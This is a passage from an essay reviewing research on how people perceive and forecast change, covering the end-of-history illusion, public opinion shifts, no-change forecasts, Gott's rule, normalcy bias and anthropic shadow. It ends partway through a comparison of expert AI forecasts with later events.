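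In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short questionnaire about traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Some, chosen at random, then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later. Quoidbach and colleagues measured the size of each difference and ignored its direction. They then compared the predictions with the recollections of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 18-year-olds expected to change by 28 with how much 28-year-olds thought they had changed since 18. The predicted changes were smaller, and the gap was about the same at every age.

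Quoidbach and colleagues found the same pattern when 2,717 people rated the importance of values such as security and success. Another 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite kinds of music, food, holiday and hobby, then said whether each had changed over the past ten years or would change over the next ten. Again, people expected less change than older people reported. For values and preferences, the gap shrank with age but remained among people over 50.

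In a smaller study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week.

Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People may like who they are and not want to think about becoming someone else. They may also find it hard to imagine how they will change and conclude that they probably won't. The second explanation would fit norm theory, in which something seems normal when alternatives to it don't come to mind.

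### Why the gap might not be an illusion

People seem to remember past changes in their personality accurately but predict too little future change. To check whether people had exaggerated their past change, Quoidbach and colleagues compared the results of their own study with MIDUS, a long-running survey in which 3,808 American adults had taken a different personality test twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed, on a scale where 1 means no change. The agreement was 0.52 for the real scores in MIDUS, 0.51 for remembered change in their own study and 0.65 for predicted change.

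Measurement noise weakens this comparison. People answer a personality test slightly differently from one week to the next, and this noise counts as change when they take the test on two occasions. Less of it arises when someone fills in both versions in one sitting. If scores on the American test taken a week apart correlated at only 0.8, and the true correlation over ten years was 0.65, the measured correlation over ten years would be about 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.52. In that case, the predictions would be right and the remembered change would be exaggerated.

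The first study also compared different people, who might understand words such as "agreeable" differently. The gap remained when Quoidbach and colleagues asked each of 613 people to both look back and look ahead. But these people were still remembering one decade and predicting another.

Another objection is that someone can expect to change without knowing how. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, gives the example of a person who might become either more shy or more gregarious, and whose most accurate prediction is their present score. Big Think reported a similar point by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg in 2013. Suppose a woman thinks that each of her five favourites has a 30% chance of changing in the next ten years. She should say "the same" to all five, because each is more likely to stay than to change. But if they change independently, there is an 83% chance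 that at least one will change, and on average one and a half will.

A detail in the supplement to the 2013 paper supports Ellenberg. Participants answered the preference questions on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which Quoidbach and colleagues reduced to "same" or "different" for clarity. The standardised effect of looking ahead rather than back was 0.19 with two categories but only 0.06 with all four. Perhaps many people looking ahead chose the less certain of the two "same" answers, which the two-category scale counted simply as predictions of no change.

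Quoidbach and colleagues partly answer Ellenberg's objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or how much they would change over the next ten. People can answer this without knowing the direction of the change, and they still expected less change than older people reported. This is the paper's best evidence against the objection, but the reports of past change rely on memory and may be exaggerated.

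The concert prices are also hard to interpret. Jarrett points out that people who looked back knew what had become of their old favourite band. They might have disliked its later albums, or already seen it several times.

### Following the same people

To test whether people expect too little change, researchers have to compare their predictions with what later happens. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, did this using data from 2,390 participants in the MIDUS study, who had rated their lives three times, about nine years apart, from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). The second time, when their average age was 55, they also rated their lives ten years earlier and the lives they expected to have ten years later.

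| What people rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Present life, first survey | 7.91 |
| Life ten years ago, as remembered in the second survey | 7.45 |
| Present life, second survey | 7.98 |
| Life in ten years, as expected in the second survey | 8.20 |
| Present life, third survey | 7.94 |

On average, people remembered an improvement of 0.53 points and expected a further 0.22, while their actual ratings hardly changed. They expected too much improvement, and their memories were off by more than their forecasts. Someone who had only the second survey might wrongly conclude that people expected too little, because the remembered change was larger than the expected change. Prati (2022) cites other studies in which people overestimated how much their satisfaction with life had improved.

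The errors also depended on age. Younger and middle-aged people expected too much improvement on average, and people over 60 expected too much decline.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that an average can stay the same while individuals change, just as the average height of a skyscraper's lifts hardly varies. They analysed the same survey, ignoring the direction of change, and found that people's ratings changed by 0.15 points more than predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, got almost the same result from their own sample, where people predicted a change of 0.82 points and their ratings changed by 0.97. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, they found that people had expected 0.26 points more improvement than occurred.

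Busseri and Harris also found that, ignoring the direction of change, 36% of individuals had expected too little change, 38% the right amount and 26% too much. They stress that most people were accurate or expected too much. But most were also accurate or expected too little, and expecting too little was the more common error.

A forecast of change can be smaller than the eventual change and still be the best one available. Suppose a woman rates her life at 8, and in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 7, 8 or 9. Her best forecast is 8, although her rating will move by two-thirds of a point on average. Random day-to-day differences in how people answer also add to the measured change. So the 0.15-point gap doesn't show that people should have predicted more change.

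People in Harris and Busseri's data would have made more accurate forecasts by predicting no change. Their ratings in the third survey correlated at 0.52 with their ratings in the second, but at only 0.36 with their own forecasts. Based on the published averages, spreads and correlations, the typical error of the forecasts was about 1.8 points, compared with about 1.5 if everyone had predicted that their rating would stay the same.

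Life satisfaction may be a special case. Harris and Busseri suggest that people think of it as easier to change than character. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compares laypeople's ratings of how much 24 characteristics change over a lifetime with changes measured in surveys that followed individuals for years. It finds that people underrate change in personality compared with change in other characteristics. Because it puts both the ratings and the measured changes on standardised scales, it cannot show whether people expect too little change overall.

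People also misjudge how others will change. In *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys*, participants thought that someone with extreme views on affirmative action, redistribution of wealth or gay marriage was less likely to change than a moderate. Yet surveys in the United States and the Netherlands found that people with extreme views tended to become more moderate over several years. This may be partly because a person at the end of a scale can move in only one direction.

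### Cultural and personal theories of change

The end-of-history gap differs between countries. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes two studies by the psychologists Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura. The first used existing data on about 5,000 middle-aged Americans and Japanese. Both groups reported more past change in their life satisfaction, family relationships and work than they predicted for the future, but the gap was larger for the Americans. In the second study, the researchers asked just over 1,600 people about their personalities and found a similar difference.

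The Japanese gap may be smaller because the Japanese remembered less change, not because they expected more. The Americans tended to describe their past personalities as worse than their present ones, while the Japanese described theirs as fairly similar. Americans with higher self-esteem reported more past change in their personalities. Haas and Omura think Americans are partly motivated by a wish to have grown and improved. Such a wish could distort memories without affecting forecasts, but the researchers had no record of how much anyone had actually changed.

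In *Culture, Change, and Prediction* (2001), Li-Jun Ji, Richard Nisbett and Yanjie Su asked Chinese and American students how likely various situations were to change, including how likely a couple who had dated for two years were to break up after university. The Chinese students generally thought change more likely. They were also more likely to expect a trend to reverse when shown graphs of, for example, the growth rate of the world economy. Ji and her colleagues connect this with a Chinese tradition of seeing change as cyclical.

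However, an American student who expects a rising line to keep rising is expecting change. The student assumes the trend will continue but could still see the present level as temporary. The Chinese answers also differ from trend damping, because a damped trend keeps its direction. Neither habit is more accurate in general, because some trends reverse and others continue.

People in the same country also differ in how changeable they think the world is. Jeremy Clifton and colleagues published a questionnaire in 2019 to measure 26 *primal world beliefs*, very general beliefs about what the world is like. Its "changing" scale measures whether a person thinks most things are always changing or stay much the same. A separate scale measures whether they think the world is getting better or worse, so the questionnaire can distinguish someone who expects a lot of change from someone who expects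 improvement.

The "changing" scale measures static-world intuition almost directly, but its items are about the world in general. No study seems to have tested whether people who see the world as static also make worse forecasts about particular things.

### How far public opinion has moved

If people were generally biased towards stability, they would underestimate how much society has already changed. Mastroianni and Dana (2022) tested this with American public opinion in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*. They asked 150 people to list subjects on which opinion had shifted over the past 50 years, then found 51 survey questions on those subjects that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. Each of the 943 Americans in a representative sample saw 20 of these questions and estimated how people had answered them in the first and latest surveys.

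On average, people overestimated the change for 29 of the 51 questions and underestimated it for ten. For another ten they got the direction wrong, which included seeing a change where there was none. They were about right on the remaining two. Mastroianni gives examples in his own account of the research, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, published on Experimental History. People greatly overestimated the rise since 1978 in willingness to vote for a woman as president. They thought support for banning handguns had grown since 1987, but it had fallen. They underestimated how far opposition to interracial marriage had dropped. In 1990, between 40% and 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the share has since fallen to single digits.

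Older people were no more accurate than younger ones, however far back the questions went. In the research on fishing, by contrast, older people usually reported more decline than younger ones. People can't observe public opinion directly, as fishers can observe their own catches, so someone who lived through the 1970s may know little more about public opinion then than someone who has watched films set in that decade.

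Mastroianni and Dana think people rely on a stereotype in which the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. In a second study, they asked people which answer to each question was more liberal. People overestimated how far opinion had moved towards that answer, while slightly underestimating how liberal opinion is today. Most of the error therefore came from thinking the past was more conservative than it was.

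Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, argue that people understand such changes better than this suggests. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data and two other American studies, which together had 2,236 participants. Across the questions in each study, the correlation between perceived and actual change was just over 0.7. Among people who thought a given attitude had changed, 70% on average had the direction right. Nearly all individuals also tended to see larger changes where larger changes had happened.

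Both papers can be right. A correlation measures whether people see more change where there was more, so it would be perfect even if everyone doubled the size of every change. Mastroianni and Dana's test is much stricter. Each question had around 370 answers, so an average guess only a few points off could count as biased. Their results show that people exaggerate many changes, but do little to show that people don't know which way society has moved.

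Vartanova and colleagues also found that people underestimated the fastest changes, such as the growth in support for gay marriage. In Harvey and Reimers's experiments, forecasts similarly leaned towards a moderate rate of change. If people judge society in the same way, they will overestimate change in attitudes that have hardly shifted and underestimate it in those that have shifted most.

People had more trouble with short and turbulent periods. For a master's thesis, *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times*, Diep (2025) asked 644 Americans how 13 features of society had changed over the first six months or the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Most people correctly judged the direction of change for five features, including depression and charitable giving. For the other eight, they did no better than chance or got the direction wrong. Their estimates were mostly too pessimistic. People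 who spent longer on their estimates were more accurate, but those with more general knowledge were not.

### The belief in moral decline

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and that people have believed this for at least 70 years. People attribute the decline both to individuals becoming less moral as they age and to each new generation being less moral than the last. But when surveys asked people how moral their contemporaries were, the answers did not get worse over time.

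Mastroianni and Gilbert explain this by combining two biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time. If this is right, the apparent decline should shrink or disappear when people think about those they know well, because they don't rely on news about them. It should also shrink for the years before they were born, which they can't remember. Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies confirmed both predictions. Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) repeated one of the studies and found the same pattern.

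PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023) reports that people tended to see a decline in the years after they were born but not in the years before. They seem to have assumed that the world was stable until their birth and then began to get worse, much as Pauly's marine scientists assumed that fish stocks were untouched at the start of their careers. A person can therefore believe that the present is changing quickly and still picture earlier history as static.

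The evidence that morality has not declined comes from surveys in which people rate their contemporaries, so it depends on the standard they use. If they judge kindness against what they are used to, the ratings could stay level while behaviour got better or worse. Moore and colleagues found that people's baseline for temperature shifts this way within a few years. Crime figures would avoid the problem, but they cover only a small part of what people mean by morality. The surveys therefore give good reason to doubt a steep moral decline, but weaker evidence that morality has not changed.

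### What would reconcile the findings

Research on perceived change in society is mostly about the past, while the dispute about change in the self is mostly about the future, so together they don't show that people expect too little change in themselves and see too much in society. Looking back, people exaggerated the improvement in their own lives as well as the liberal shift in public opinion and, apparently, the decline in morals. Tonn and his colleagues did ask people about both humankind's future and their own, but gave no date for humankind's. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to ask people how public attitudes will change over the next ten years, then check the predictions against later surveys.

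The direction of a change matters as well as its amount. *Why We Believe the Future Will Feel Better* (Urban, 2025) summarises four experiments in Norway and the United States in which people predicted more happiness and meaning in their future than they recalled from their past. They were also optimistic about their friends' futures, but not their enemies'. Wanting good things to happen to people one likes can explain that difference, but a general expectation of stability can't.

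Perhaps people exaggerate change when they have a theory about its direction, and expect little when they have none. Ross's theory of personal memory implies the same about the change people remember. A woman of 30 may believe that life gets better with age, and so expect to be happier at 40. She has no theory about which band she will like by then, so she expects it to be her present favourite. This would explain why people can expect too much change in one part of their lives and almost none in another.

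Mastroianni and Dana's second study offers some support. People overestimated the liberal shift more on questions they thought had more to do with being liberal or conservative, where a theory that society has become more liberal should influence them most. On immigration, however, people thought attitudes had become more hostile when they had become friendlier. Mastroianni suggests that people drew this conclusion from Donald Trump's election. That is plausible, but if any striking event can replace the usual theory, the explanation will fit almost any result. To test this explanation, researchers would need to record people's theories first and use them to predict which changes people will exaggerate.

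## When expecting no change is the best forecast

The people in Harris and Busseri's study would have forecast their own life satisfaction better by predicting no change. Professionals who forecast prices and sales often do no better than a no-change forecast, because in many series it is hard to find a more accurate predictor than the latest value.

### Random walks

A *random walk* is a series in which each value equals the one before plus a random step that averages zero. If a pound costs $1.30 today and exchange rates follow a random walk, the best forecast for tomorrow is $1.30. The best forecast for next year is also $1.30, because the steps in between average zero. A recent rise doesn't make another rise more likely, since each step is independent of earlier ones.

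Even when no change is the best forecast, it can be far off. Random changes partly cancel out, so the typical error grows with the square root of the time elapsed. If the pound typically moves by 3% a month, the typical error after a year is 3% × √12, or about 10%. Someone who makes this kind of no-change forecast expects the pound to move but doesn't know which way.

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested whether economists could do better. The leading models explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade balances. Meese and Rogoff refitted them every month from November 1976, using only the data available by then, and forecast up to 12 months ahead. They also gave the models an advantage that no real forecaster has, the actual later values of interest rates and the other explanatory variables. In the main comparison,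 none of the economic models had a smaller typical error than a no-change forecast. The same happened when Meese and Rogoff put price levels into the models in place of money supplies. These are the typical errors after 12 months in that version, in per cent:

| Dollar against | No-change forecast | Three economic models |
|---|---|---|
| German mark | 13.0 | 15.3 to 17.5 |
| Japanese yen | 18.3 | 20.6 to 21.8 |
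| British pound | 10.0 | 12.3 to 14.8 |
| Basket of currencies | 8.7 | 9.5 to 10.5 |

A few variants did slightly better than a no-change forecast for one currency at one horizon, but none did so consistently. This doesn't prove that exchange rates are a random walk. A model with several numbers to estimate from a few years of data will get each of them somewhat wrong. A no-change forecast has nothing to estimate, so it can beat a model that is closer to the truth.

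Economists have tried to overturn the result ever since. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published comparisons of exchange rate models with the random walk and found that the models' errors were 4% larger on average. Models based on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates drift towards the level at which goods cost the same in both countries, did better than the rest. Longer-range forecasts and those that pooled data from several countries also did better, as Engel, Mark and West had argued in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*.

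Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report that a standard model has fitted the dollar well since 1999, accounting for between a quarter and two-fifths of its monthly variation against most major currencies. The same model fitted badly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. They think the fit improved because central banks began to target inflation credibly, which left less room for self-fulfilling expectations. The model explains each month's movement partly by that month's interest rates, so anyone using it to forecast next month's exchange rate would have to forecast next month's interest rates too. But if Engel and Wu are right, how well a no-change forecast performs relative to the models depends partly on monetary policy.

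No-change forecasts also serve as a benchmark in forecasting competitions. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes a contest in which 5,507 teams forecast sales of Walmart products 28 days ahead. Only 48.4% of the teams beat a no-change forecast, and 35.8% beat one that allowed for seasonal patterns. Just 7.5% beat the best benchmark, a standard method that averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. The five winning teams had errors over 20% smaller than that benchmark's, so the sales could be predicted more accurately, but most teams failed to do so. Part of the problem was that teams chose poorly among their own forecasts, since 63.7% had submitted at least one set that would have beaten the no-change forecast.

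### Guessing how long things last

Ordinary people do better than this when they know the kind of thing they are forecasting. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) gave 350 undergraduates one number and asked them to predict a total, such as how much a film will take altogether if it has taken $10 million so far, or how long a man will live if he is 39.

The right answer depends on how such totals are distributed. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that people come across the film or the man at a random point, combined this with real data on films and lifespans, and took as the best guess the total that is equally likely to be too high or too low. This gives three different rules:

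- Lifespans follow a bell curve, so the best guess for a man of 18, 39 or 51 is about 75 years, and a man of 96 gets only a little more than he has already had.
- A few films earn vastly more than the rest, so the best guess is a multiple of the takings so far, about 1.5 times.
- For the reigns of pharaohs, the best guess is the time served so far plus a constant.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best guesses for lifespans, film takings, film lengths, poems and terms in Congress, and close to them for baking cakes. For pharaohs, they correctly added the same number of years however long the pharaoh had already ruled, but they added too many. The best guess from the real data is about six and a half more years. Another group of students put the typical reign at 30 years, which implies adding about 12, and this matched the first group's answers. Griffiths and Tenenbaum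 suggest that the students were thinking of modern monarchs and didn't allow enough for how short lives were in ancient Egypt.

These were medians, and a group's median can be accurate even when its members' individual estimates are not. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, showed that the results would look much the same if each student had remembered only two examples of each thing. Marcus and Davis (2013) dispute the wider claim that human thinking is close to optimal, partly because researchers can choose tasks that support the claim. Accuracy also depends on familiarity. The Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus route* describes a study in which Australians knew roughly how long cakes bake but greatly overestimated the length of bus routes in Beijing, while Chinese participants did better with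 buses than with cakes.

So people can have a good sense of how long something will last when they have seen many similar things end. Nobody has seen several industrial eras begin and end, so anyone guessing how long this one will last has to reason by analogy, as the students did with the pharaohs, and can easily choose a poor analogy.

### Gott's rule

The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how much longer something will last when the forecaster knows only its age. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed that an observer is not in a special position, and so is equally likely to encounter the thing at any point in its life. There is then a 95% chance that the observer encounters it during the middle 95% of its life. At the start of that period, 1/40 of the life has passed and the time remaining is 39 times the thing's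 age; at the end, 39/40 has passed and the time remaining is 1/39 of its age. The 95% range for the remaining time is therefore 1/39 to 39 times the present age.

For an institution that is 80 years old, the range is from about 2 years to 3,120. The rule also gives the chance of lasting at least *Y* times the present age again:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + Y)

The institution has an even chance of lasting another 80 years, an 89% chance of lasting another ten, and a 99% chance of lasting one more. Even someone who knows nothing else about it should expect it to still exist next year.

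Gott tested the rule on 44 New York shows that were running on one day in May 1993. According to *How to Predict Everything*, 36 had closed by the time of writing, all within his ranges. This is less impressive than it sounds because the ranges were so wide. For a show that had been running for a year, any closing date between nine days and 39 years later would have counted as a success.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves argues that the usual derivations of the rule are wrong. He accepts that half of all things now in progress are less than halfway through, but says this applies only before the observer learns their ages. Once she knows a thing's age, her prediction should depend on how long things of that kind usually last, which she can't work out from the argument about special positions. For example, Gott's rule gives a 12-year-old dog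 an even chance of reaching 24. Physics World reports that Caves proposed a bet on the lifespans of a group of dogs, and that Gott replied "I don't do bets" and considered this one biased against him.

The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, reply that Gott never meant his rule to apply to dogs, because he says evidence about lifespans should override it. They imagine a traveller who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been spouting for minutes and another for years. She would be much more surprised to see the older one stop while she watched. This seems right, and it is enough to show that age can be evidence of durability.

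Gott's exact numbers require a particular prior, in which the probability of a given lifespan is inversely proportional to its length. Monton and Kierland think the best argument for this prior is that it gives equivalent predictions whether the traveller measures in minutes or years, and whenever she arrives. Caves similarly concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable timescale, which are few. The students Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested didn't double every number they were given, as they would have if they had used Gott's prior for everything.

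Gott applied the rule to *Homo sapiens* and estimated, from the species' age of 200,000 years, that it will last another 5,100 years to 7.8 million years. This is one of the less suitable uses of the rule because people have other evidence, including how long other mammal species last and which dangers are new.

### Where no change fails

A no-change forecast does badly when a quantity grows steadily, but the failure takes time to show. Suppose a series grows by 4% a year and also moves at random by about 10% a year. After one year, the random movement is typically much larger than the growth. But growth adds up in proportion to time, while the typical random movement increases only with the square root of time, so the two are about equal after six years and growth is larger after that. Someone who checks no-change forecasts only against the next year's figures will probably miss the problem.

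A sudden regime shift can ruin a no-change forecast without such a slow build-up. From September 2011, the Swiss central bank refused to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. For more than three years, anyone who predicted each day that it would stay above that level was right. On 15 January 2015 the bank gave up the limit, and by the evening a euro bought only about one franc. Past exchange rates were little help in estimating the chance of this, and the experiments on system neglect suggest that people judge such chances poorly even when they are told the odds.

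Rare but very damaging events are a different problem, because a forecast of no change can be accurate and still lead to bad preparations. Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of flooding a town and doing £200 million of damage. A forecaster who says every January that there will be no flood will be right in 99 years out of 100, on average. If the council relies on this forecast and builds nothing, floods will do an average of £2 million of damage a year. A barrier that costs £1 million a year and stops the flood would be worth building, even though in almost every year there would be no flood to stop. The chance of at least one flood is 26% over a 30-year mortgage and 55% over an 80-year life.

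Now suppose the town has no barrier, and a second forecaster warns of a flood in five years out of 100, including the year when it comes. She is wrong four times and he is wrong only once. But if emergency measures cost £5 million each time and prevent all the damage, following her advice costs £25 million over the century and following his costs £200 million. In general, a precaution that works is worth taking when

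chance of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents

The threshold for the emergency measures is 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%. Taking them every year would be wasteful, since the chance is normally 1%, but they would be well worth taking after one of her warnings, when it is 20%.

### Normalcy bias and false alarms

The people in that town would hear four false alarms for every flood. Disaster researchers use the term *normalcy bias* for a tendency to disbelieve or play down signs of danger because things have so far been normal. They often infer this bias when people are slow to leave.

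After the tsunami of March 2011, the Japanese government surveyed 870 survivors in the three worst-hit prefectures. About 57% had left as soon as the shaking stopped, 31% had done something else first, and 11% had left only when the water was close or already on them. Of those who delayed, about a fifth had gone home first and another fifth had gone to find or collect relatives. Only about a tenth said they delayed because no tsunami had followed earlier earthquakes, and about as many because they hadn't thought of a tsunami. These last two reasons come closest to normalcy bias, whereas people who went to fetch relatives may have fully understood the danger.

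People also have good reason to doubt some warnings. In the United States, roughly three in four tornado warnings have been false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was higher by a typical amount. That suggests people learn how reliable their warnings are. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who questioned coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996, found that earlier false alarms had little effect on decisions to evacuate. Perhaps people depend less on official warnings for hurricanes than for tornadoes because they can follow a hurricane on television for days and judge the danger themselves.

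Whether it is sensible to doubt a warning depends on how much trouble it is to respond. Spending half an hour in the cellar is so little trouble that it is well worth doing even if the tornado siren is right only one time in four, and even though most houses in the area will escape if a tornado does come. Leaving town for three days costs a family wages and hotel bills, so some will reasonably wait for a better forecast.

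In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it. Both groups had presumably experienced equally many false fire alarms, so those can't explain the difference. The calm of the other two people does. Other people's calm is some evidence of safety, since they may know something, but it was bad evidence here and would also be bad evidence in a real fire if everyone were waiting for somebody else to move.

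None of these studies measures how much of the delay is due to bias. To measure it, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how likely they think a warning is to be true, compare their answers with the warning's record, and then see who acts on it. If one warning in four is genuine, normalcy bias in the strict sense would show up as estimates well below one in four. People who know the true rate and still don't take shelter have misjudged the stakes.

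### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

The Japanese survey could question only survivors, and those who waited longest were probably less likely to survive. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that the record of the Earth's past has a similar gap. People can exist only on a planet where no catastrophe prevented them from evolving, so they should find fewer traces of such catastrophes in its past than the true rate would suggest.

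Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, with a probability *P* of happening and a probability *Q* that observers appear anyway. If it doesn't happen, observers appear for certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that observers find the catastrophe in their past is:

P × Q ÷ (1 − P + P × Q)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the catastrophe strikes 500 of every 1,000 planets. Observers appear on 50 of these and on all of the other 500, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% for the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, and this factor grows without limit as *Q* falls towards zero. The argument applies to very large asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions, particularly fairly recent ones, after which life would have had little time to recover. It hardly applies to records of a plague that kills a third of a continent's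 people, because plenty of people survive to write about it.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the record is biased in this way. The dispute depends largely on whether a person's own existence counts as evidence. Suppose a woman thinks the universe is equally likely to be safe, with catastrophes on 10% of planets, or dangerous, with catastrophes on 90%. Suppose also that observers never appear on a planet after a catastrophe, so her own planet's record had to be clean. If she takes her existence for granted, the clean record is no evidence either way, and she should still give the safe universe a probability of 50%. If she counts her existence as evidence, she should raise that probability to 90%, because a planet was nine times as likely to produce someone like her in the safe universe. Someone who had never heard of observation selection,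 and simply treated the clean record as evidence of safety, would also arrive at 90%, so on this view there is no bias to correct.

The philosopher John Leslie gives an example that supports counting one's own existence as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He couldn't have observed anything else, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they meant to miss. Bostrom objects that someone who always counts existence as evidence must favour theories with more observers, even before testing them. A physicist could then be nearly certain that the universe is enormous without looking through a telescope. The prisoner's case seems the better guide here, because he is asking about a danger to himself and not about how many other people exist, but philosophers have not settled the question.

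Some records of past disasters avoid survivorship bias. Craters on the Moon show how often large objects have struck this part of the solar system, and no impact there would have prevented people from evolving here. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall instead estimated a limit on the risk from how long humanity has survived. If natural disasters had a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be only 10%, so the true rate is probably lower. They found that survivorship bias was unlikely to change this limit much, and the extinction rates of other mammals are consistent with it.

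That long record covers only dangers that existed throughout it. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the same calculation for that period rules out only annual risks above about 1 in 35.

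## What people expected of AI and what happened

People have been making dated forecasts about AI for years, and enough of the dates have passed to compare some forecasts with events. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation in business, tested the psychology most directly. He expected people to underestimate AI because they underestimate exponential growth. In September 2017 he asked 213 Americans when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or had first done so. By his count, machines had already managed four of them:

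| Task | Year machines did it | Median answer in 2017 | Answered "never" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10 |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15 |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7 |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5 |

Most people were therefore wrong about what AI could already do, which is different from expecting little change. Someone who guessed 2020, not having heard that a program called Libratus had beaten four poker professionals earlier that year, still expected such a win within three years. Some people may also have imagined harder tasks than Meikle did. His main cancer example was IBM's Watson, which proposed the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, but choosing a treatment is a different task from identifying a cancer.

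The median answer for when AI would write computer programs as good as those written by humans was 2030, and 15% said never. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May of that year. The figure is the company's own, but the 2030 estimate now looks too late.

Meikle also asked 388 people about more distant prospects. Their median date for an even chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with 2045 for AI experts in an earlier survey. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, laypeople said 2030 and experts said 2040. Meikle had predicted that laypeople would give later dates than experts. The comparison is loose because the experts answered several years before the laypeople, but it gives no sign that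 the public thought AI had stopped advancing.

### Not wanting it to happen

Meikle's other explanation was *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reach conclusions one wants to be true. In one study, 802 people chose whether humans or computers were more intelligent and by how much, from 100 to a million times, and then how fast computers improve, from 1% to 250% a year. Meikle calculated what their answers implied for 50 years later. A person who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

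Some participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the calculated result on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.29 for the questions about humans and 4.54 for those about chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

Meikle concluded that people accept assumptions about growth but reject unwelcome consequences. However, he didn't ask how strongly people agreed with their own assumptions, so the study can't show that they accepted the assumptions more readily than the consequences. Both averages were also slightly above the midpoint of the scale. People may have found the chimpanzee result easier to believe because chimpanzees are easier to outdo. They also couldn't answer that humans and computers were about equal, since the smallest difference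 they could choose was a hundredfold.

Meikle asked 639 people how far they agreed with statements such as that machines will be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain statements, 4.15 when they included a pleasant consequence, such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 when they included an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. Pleasant consequences barely changed agreement, so the unpleasantness probably mattered. But some people may have agreed less because they doubted, as many economists do, that mass unemployment would follow, even if they believed that machines will do most tasks.

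In a study of 909 people, Meikle tested whether unwelcome consequences made exponential growth bias worse, and found no clear sign that they did.

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) reports two experiments on the subject. According to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle and Bonner concluded that people reject unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they chose the growth rate themselves. The article also quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

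### What AI researchers expected

Experts also lost track of what AI could do. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in the summer of 2022 she put the same questions to a new and larger group. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared both sets of answers with events up to about 2023. These are some of the milestones:

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | Reached, by Alexander's grading |
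|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
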